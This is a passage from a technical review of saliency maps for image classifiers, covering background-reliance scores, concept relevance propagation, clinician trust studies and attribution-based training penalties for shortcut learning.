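A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so models with different tolerance for noise can be compared fairly. A model with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8 has an RFS of 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A model with 0.9 and 1.0 has a smaller gap but an RFS of 1, because no larger gap is possible at an average of 0.95. Small measurement errors can therefore change the RFS a lot when accuracy is close to perfect.

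Moayeri and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a new last layer, and every model reached at least 90% accuracy on clean pictures. ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples had the lowest RFS, much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. Contrastive training also lowered RFS. These results were surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on the background to weakness against adversarial examples.

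Moayeri and colleagues then measured how well each model's Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object outlines. The average overlap was similar across models, despite the large differences in RFS. Someone comparing only the heatmaps would have concluded that the training methods had little effect on how much the models used backgrounds. The maps were more useful for identifying particular cues. When they sorted images by how little importance the maps assigned to the object, they found ships that the models recognised by water and birds that the models recognised by branches.

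The noise results are also ambiguous, because noise in the background may confuse a network even if it never used the background as evidence, and some training methods may prevent this better than others. Replacing the background with plain grey gave a partly independent check. The adversarially trained ResNets and one type of contrastive network were again affected most, which makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to noise. But a grey background is also unfamiliar. Swapping in backgrounds from other photographs would keep every part of the picture natural, and would also show whether a network classifies a ship on grass as something else.

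## From a highlighted region to a claim about reasoning

Biologists decide whether an ovarian follicle has begun to grow by counting the layers of cells around the egg. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used 1,507 microscope pictures in which the follicle's size usually gives the same answer: 776 of the 931 resting follicles are small, and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large. A rule based only on size would be right 82% of the time. Their network scored 84.5% on test pictures, but only 48.1% on the worst of the four combinations of size and stage. A heatmap that highlights the follicle would be equally consistent with a network that counts layers and one that measures size. The heatmap could hardly highlight anything else, because a mask hides the surrounding tissue.

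Someone looking at such a map might conclude any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The highlighted region affects the network's output.
2. A particular feature in the region, such as the number of cell layers, affects the output.
3. The training design made the network use that feature.
4. The network reasons as an expert would.

### The evidence each claim needs

Testing the first claim requires editing the region and comparing the effect with that of edits elsewhere. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammogram classifiers, fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and records how far the classifier's score falls. It then subtracts the average fall from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

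Kuturin and colleagues set a stricter rule for their detector of AI-generated photographs. Removing the region a map highlights must lower the detector's score more than removing the region highlighted by the best map made without using the detector, such as a blob in the centre. No variant of Grad-CAM met this rule on either edited or fully generated photographs, so a Grad-CAM map of that detector can't support even the first claim by itself.

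For the second claim, the researcher has to change one feature and leave the rest alone, for instance by comparing follicles of equal size with different numbers of layers. Many edits also change other features. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray network in which one component gave high attention weights to written annotations in the corner. Replacing the annotation with a grey patch raised attention on the lungs nearly eightfold, but attention on the corner also rose because the patch stood out. Filling the area with realistic texture worked better, lowering attention on the corner in 158 of 200 images and raising attention on the lungs in 140. The paper concludes that the annotation causes the behaviour. But attention weights are a kind of heatmap, so these figures don't show that the network's diagnosis changed.

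Supporting the third claim requires several models per design, and designs that differ only in the feature. The claim fails if a design accidentally introduces a second cue. Delzer and Bender built a training set of tissue images in which a colour cast, which differs between two hospitals, almost always matched the cancer label. A few images from one hospital also had a black bar across them, and all of these happened to be in the healthy class. Someone comparing this design with a balanced one could mistake an effect of the bar for an effect of the colour.

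The cause may also be missing from the picture that the heatmap explains. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a red square to training pictures of sheep but not to the test pictures. The network classified an unmarked sheep as a cow. Grad-CAM could not highlight the square, because the test picture had none. The square was highlighted by a second method, which traces a prediction back to influential training pictures and then to regions within them. Retraining without the squares would show whether they caused the mistake.

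Supporting the fourth claim would require showing that the network and the experts respond alike when features vary separately, especially when the expert's feature and a correlated one point to different answers. Good predictions alone don't show this. Several of Re Depaolini and Hasson's networks reached about 80% of the highest correlation that the noise in human authenticity ratings allows. But architectures with similar accuracy had different maps, so they call such explanations "weak evidence for cognitive mechanism".

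Some medical papers go well beyond the first claim without an edit. *TrustNet*, which describes a stroke detector for CT scans, interprets heatmaps of six randomly chosen scans. Where the detector correctly found a stroke, the maps covered the visible damage, and the paper takes this as a sign that the lesion drives the decision. Damaged tissue looks dark on these scans, so a network that responds to any dark patch could produce the same maps. The paper also interprets each map in light of the case's known outcome. It treats diffuse maps for missed strokes as failures to recognise the lesion and faint maps for healthy patients as normal.

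### One region, several features

When a heatmap highlights an eye, the classifier may be responding to the eye's shape, its colour, the texture of the skin around it or, in a face morph, a trace of blending. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents three portraits in which an age classifier's heatmaps all highlight the eyes. According to its analysis, the network relied on large irises to recognise a young child, on the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for an adult of 25 to 32, and on wrinkles and tear sacs for a person over 60.

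An ordinary heatmap adds together the contributions of different units, so two networks can have the same heatmap over an eye while weighting its features differently. For example, both might give the eye an importance of 0.6, but one gets 0.5 from units that respond to the iris and 0.1 from units that respond to wrinkles, and the other gets the reverse.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) separates the contributions. It starts as LRP does, passing relevance backwards from the score for a category. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different places, and sets the rest to zero:

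$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

Here $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The backward pass then continues to the pixels. The resulting map shows where the channel's pattern contributed, and the sum of the map's scores shows how much.

To identify the pattern, Achtibat and colleagues search a collection of pictures for those in which the channel received the most relevance. They use relevance instead of activity because a channel can respond strongly to something without supporting the category. In one network, for example, four channels responded to buttons. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while the one for keyboard-style buttons had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

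For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head, but CRP attributed the largest contribution to channels for dotted plumage. A channel for red spots was relevant both on the head and at a red stripe in the tail, which suggests colour mattered.

The authors chose names such as "red spot" by interpreting the example pictures, and they call these interpretations subjective. If every example shows a small, round, red spot, the reader can't tell whether the channel responds to colour or shape, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. A feature can also be spread over several channels, and one channel can respond to several features. For example, one channel responded to watermarks on pictures of safes, and also to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

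Channel 10 in one network need not correspond to channel 10 in another, so a researcher comparing training designs has to match channels by their example pictures, which takes more judgement. CRP also shares LRP's tendencies, including the one that placed relevance on the genuine eye of a morph. Testing the feature still requires an intervention. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that these channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive.

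### How people read heatmaps

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people spot a faulty model. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. For each explanation method, 25 crowdworkers saw explanations for pictures with the border and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

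| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw Grad-CAM maps wrongly blamed the border in almost half the cases where it had no effect. Those who saw Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, yet reported the highest confidence, about 77%. All participants knew which artifact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help anyone discover an unknown one.

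An uninformative map can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, describes experiments in which people studied a few examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new pictures. One group saw maps of whatever stood out visually, computed without the classifier, and predicted less accurately than people who saw no explanation. Attribution methods whose maps mostly follow visual salience may carry the same risk.

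Other studies ask people for their impressions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students each rated 60 pairs of pictures and maps on whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings can't show whether the trust is justified. To test that, a study would have to include cases where the model is wrong and record whether people notice.

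Such tests are rare in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these six found a benefit, and both used explanations designed for that purpose.

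The larger studies in the review suggest that heatmaps add little benefit beyond the prediction itself. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. When the explanations led the neurosurgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who received predictions with Grad-CAM maps did not change their diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy significantly further, although, according to the title, it increased trust and confidence.

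Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions. People had designed the heatmaps by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't explain the result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that may explain why. Participants took explanations as "a general signal of competence" and did not judge each one by its content.

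Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of the medical studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had only ten clinicians. Most concern diagnosis, which is a different task from working out what a classifier has learned. Explanations based on concepts or similar cases did better than heatmaps in several studies, but few have compared them directly.

Readers also infer for themselves which feature of a highlighted region the classifier used. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a map highlighted the eyes of a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, and a medical expert said that it emphasised the downward slant of the eyelids, a classic sign. A network that used the distance between the eyes might have produced much the same map.

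### Choosing which maps to show

The researchers examined the Noonan example and one other because the explanations seemed to have made an unusually large difference in those cases. Examples chosen this way can suggest mechanisms, but they are a poor guide to the typical case. If the importance of a watermark region is normally distributed across pictures, the highest value among 100 pictures will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Publishing only that picture can make two nearly identical designs look very different.

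A small random sample avoids this bias but can miss a shortcut. Delzer and Bender note that a map may look valid only because the picture does not contain the cue. If a fifth of the pictures have a copyright tag, as in the horse photographs, a random sample of six will contain no tagged picture 26% of the time. It is better to fix the selection rule before making the maps. The researcher could show the pictures at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of region share, next to a plot of the values for every test picture.

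### Training on the heatmap itself

Some training designs penalise importance outside an approved region. The best-known version, "right for the right reasons", uses a mask $m$ that is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write its objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

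The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises large gradients at irrelevant pixels, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ small. If training succeeds, the gradient map is dark outside the approved region because the second term penalises gradients there. A clean map therefore shows that the penalty reduced those gradients, but it is weak evidence that the model changed which cues it uses.

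A simple function shows how the two can come apart. Let $w$ be the brightness of a watermark, which is either 0 or 1 in every training picture, and let the score be

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(w-0.5)}}$$

The slope is about 0.0009 at both $w=0$ and $w=1$, so the penalty is almost zero. Yet adding the watermark takes the score from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The score rises steeply between these two values of $w$, where there are no training pictures.

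Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient within some distance of each picture when only the irrelevant pixels vary. In the example, a search that reached $w=0.5$ would find a slope of 5. If the slope never exceeded 0.01 between $w=0$ and $w=1$, adding the watermark could not change the score by more than 0.01. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so they approximate it by random sampling, a gradient-based search or calculating an upper bound. They report accuracy averaging 6 percentage points higher than with the best earlier methods. This gain is better evidence than a clean map, provided the shortcut does not help on the test pictures.

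Even a perfect penalty does not remove shortcuts inside the approved region. For example, a network can still measure a follicle's size when the mask surrounds the follicle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accepts that steering a model away from a known confounder by penalising an attribution method's scores supports the method, but adds that this does not replace tests of faithfulness.

Delzer and Bender's comparison of correction methods shows how much the benefit of a related penalty, RR-ClArC, can vary. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to a cue in the network's internal activations instead of in a region of pixels. It estimates the direction in which the activations shift when the cue is present, then fine-tunes the network to respond less to that direction. This requires labels identifying which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried both the true labels and labels obtained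 by clustering heatmaps.

There were nine training sets. All except the follicle set had 800 training pictures, with only eight in each combination that broke the link between cue and class. In the "two-sided" sets, the cue matched the label in 98% of the pictures in each class. In the "one-sided" sets, the cue was unbalanced in only one class. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations for the five sets where clustering produced usable labels.

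| Training set and cue | Uncorrected | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, labels from clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness, two-sided | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Squares, background brightness, one-sided | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Smiles, watermark opacity, two-sided | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Tissue, colour cast, one-sided | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

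Across the nine sets, the penalty with true labels changed this accuracy by between −0.3 and +28.5 points. In the one-sided tissue set, average accuracy hardly changed but accuracy in the worst group rose from 42.1% to 54.9%, so the penalty redistributed the errors. With labels from clusters, the penalty made the follicle network perform worse than it did with no correction.

Delzer and Bender corrected one starting network per dataset, and most datasets had only two validation pictures per rare combination, so differences of a few points may be chance. The large differences still show that adding a penalty to the objective does not guarantee a model that works without the cue. A more consistent method edits pictures until the network changes its answer, has an unbiased judge check whether the true class changed, and adds the misleading edits to the training set with their correct labels.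 It gave the highest average accuracy in six of the nine datasets.

### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Heatmaps can be useful without proving any of the four claims. Researchers can only edit a cue they have thought of, and heatmaps have pointed to cues that nobody had thought to test. They drew attention to the copyright tag and the padding in the PASCAL photographs and to the laterality markers in the Covid X-rays, and tests with edited images later confirmed all three.

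Concept-based maps can extend the search to other categories. After finding the watermark channel on a picture of a safe, Achtibat and colleagues looked for other categories where it was relevant. They found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, often faint enough that a person checking the data could easily miss them.

Delzer and Bender's clusters of heatmaps revealed two unplanned cues, the black bar on the tissue images and a link between background colour and hair colour in portraits. Delzer and Bender did not test how much the networks relied on either cue, so both remain hypotheses about what the networks had learned.

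Missed cues are a more serious problem than false alarms in this role, because checking a false alarm takes only an edit and a few runs of the model. The clusters matched background brightness in the squares almost perfectly but never separated the portraits by gender, the cue that Delzer and Bender had planted there. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so they usually drew the cluster boundaries by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same groups.

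The maps that were easiest to read were not always the most useful. On the portraits, clear heatmaps often failed to form meaningful clusters, while on the squares, maps of lower visual quality often formed very good ones. Delzer and Bender suggest that the maps' usefulness depends on whether they are consistent within a group and different between groups.
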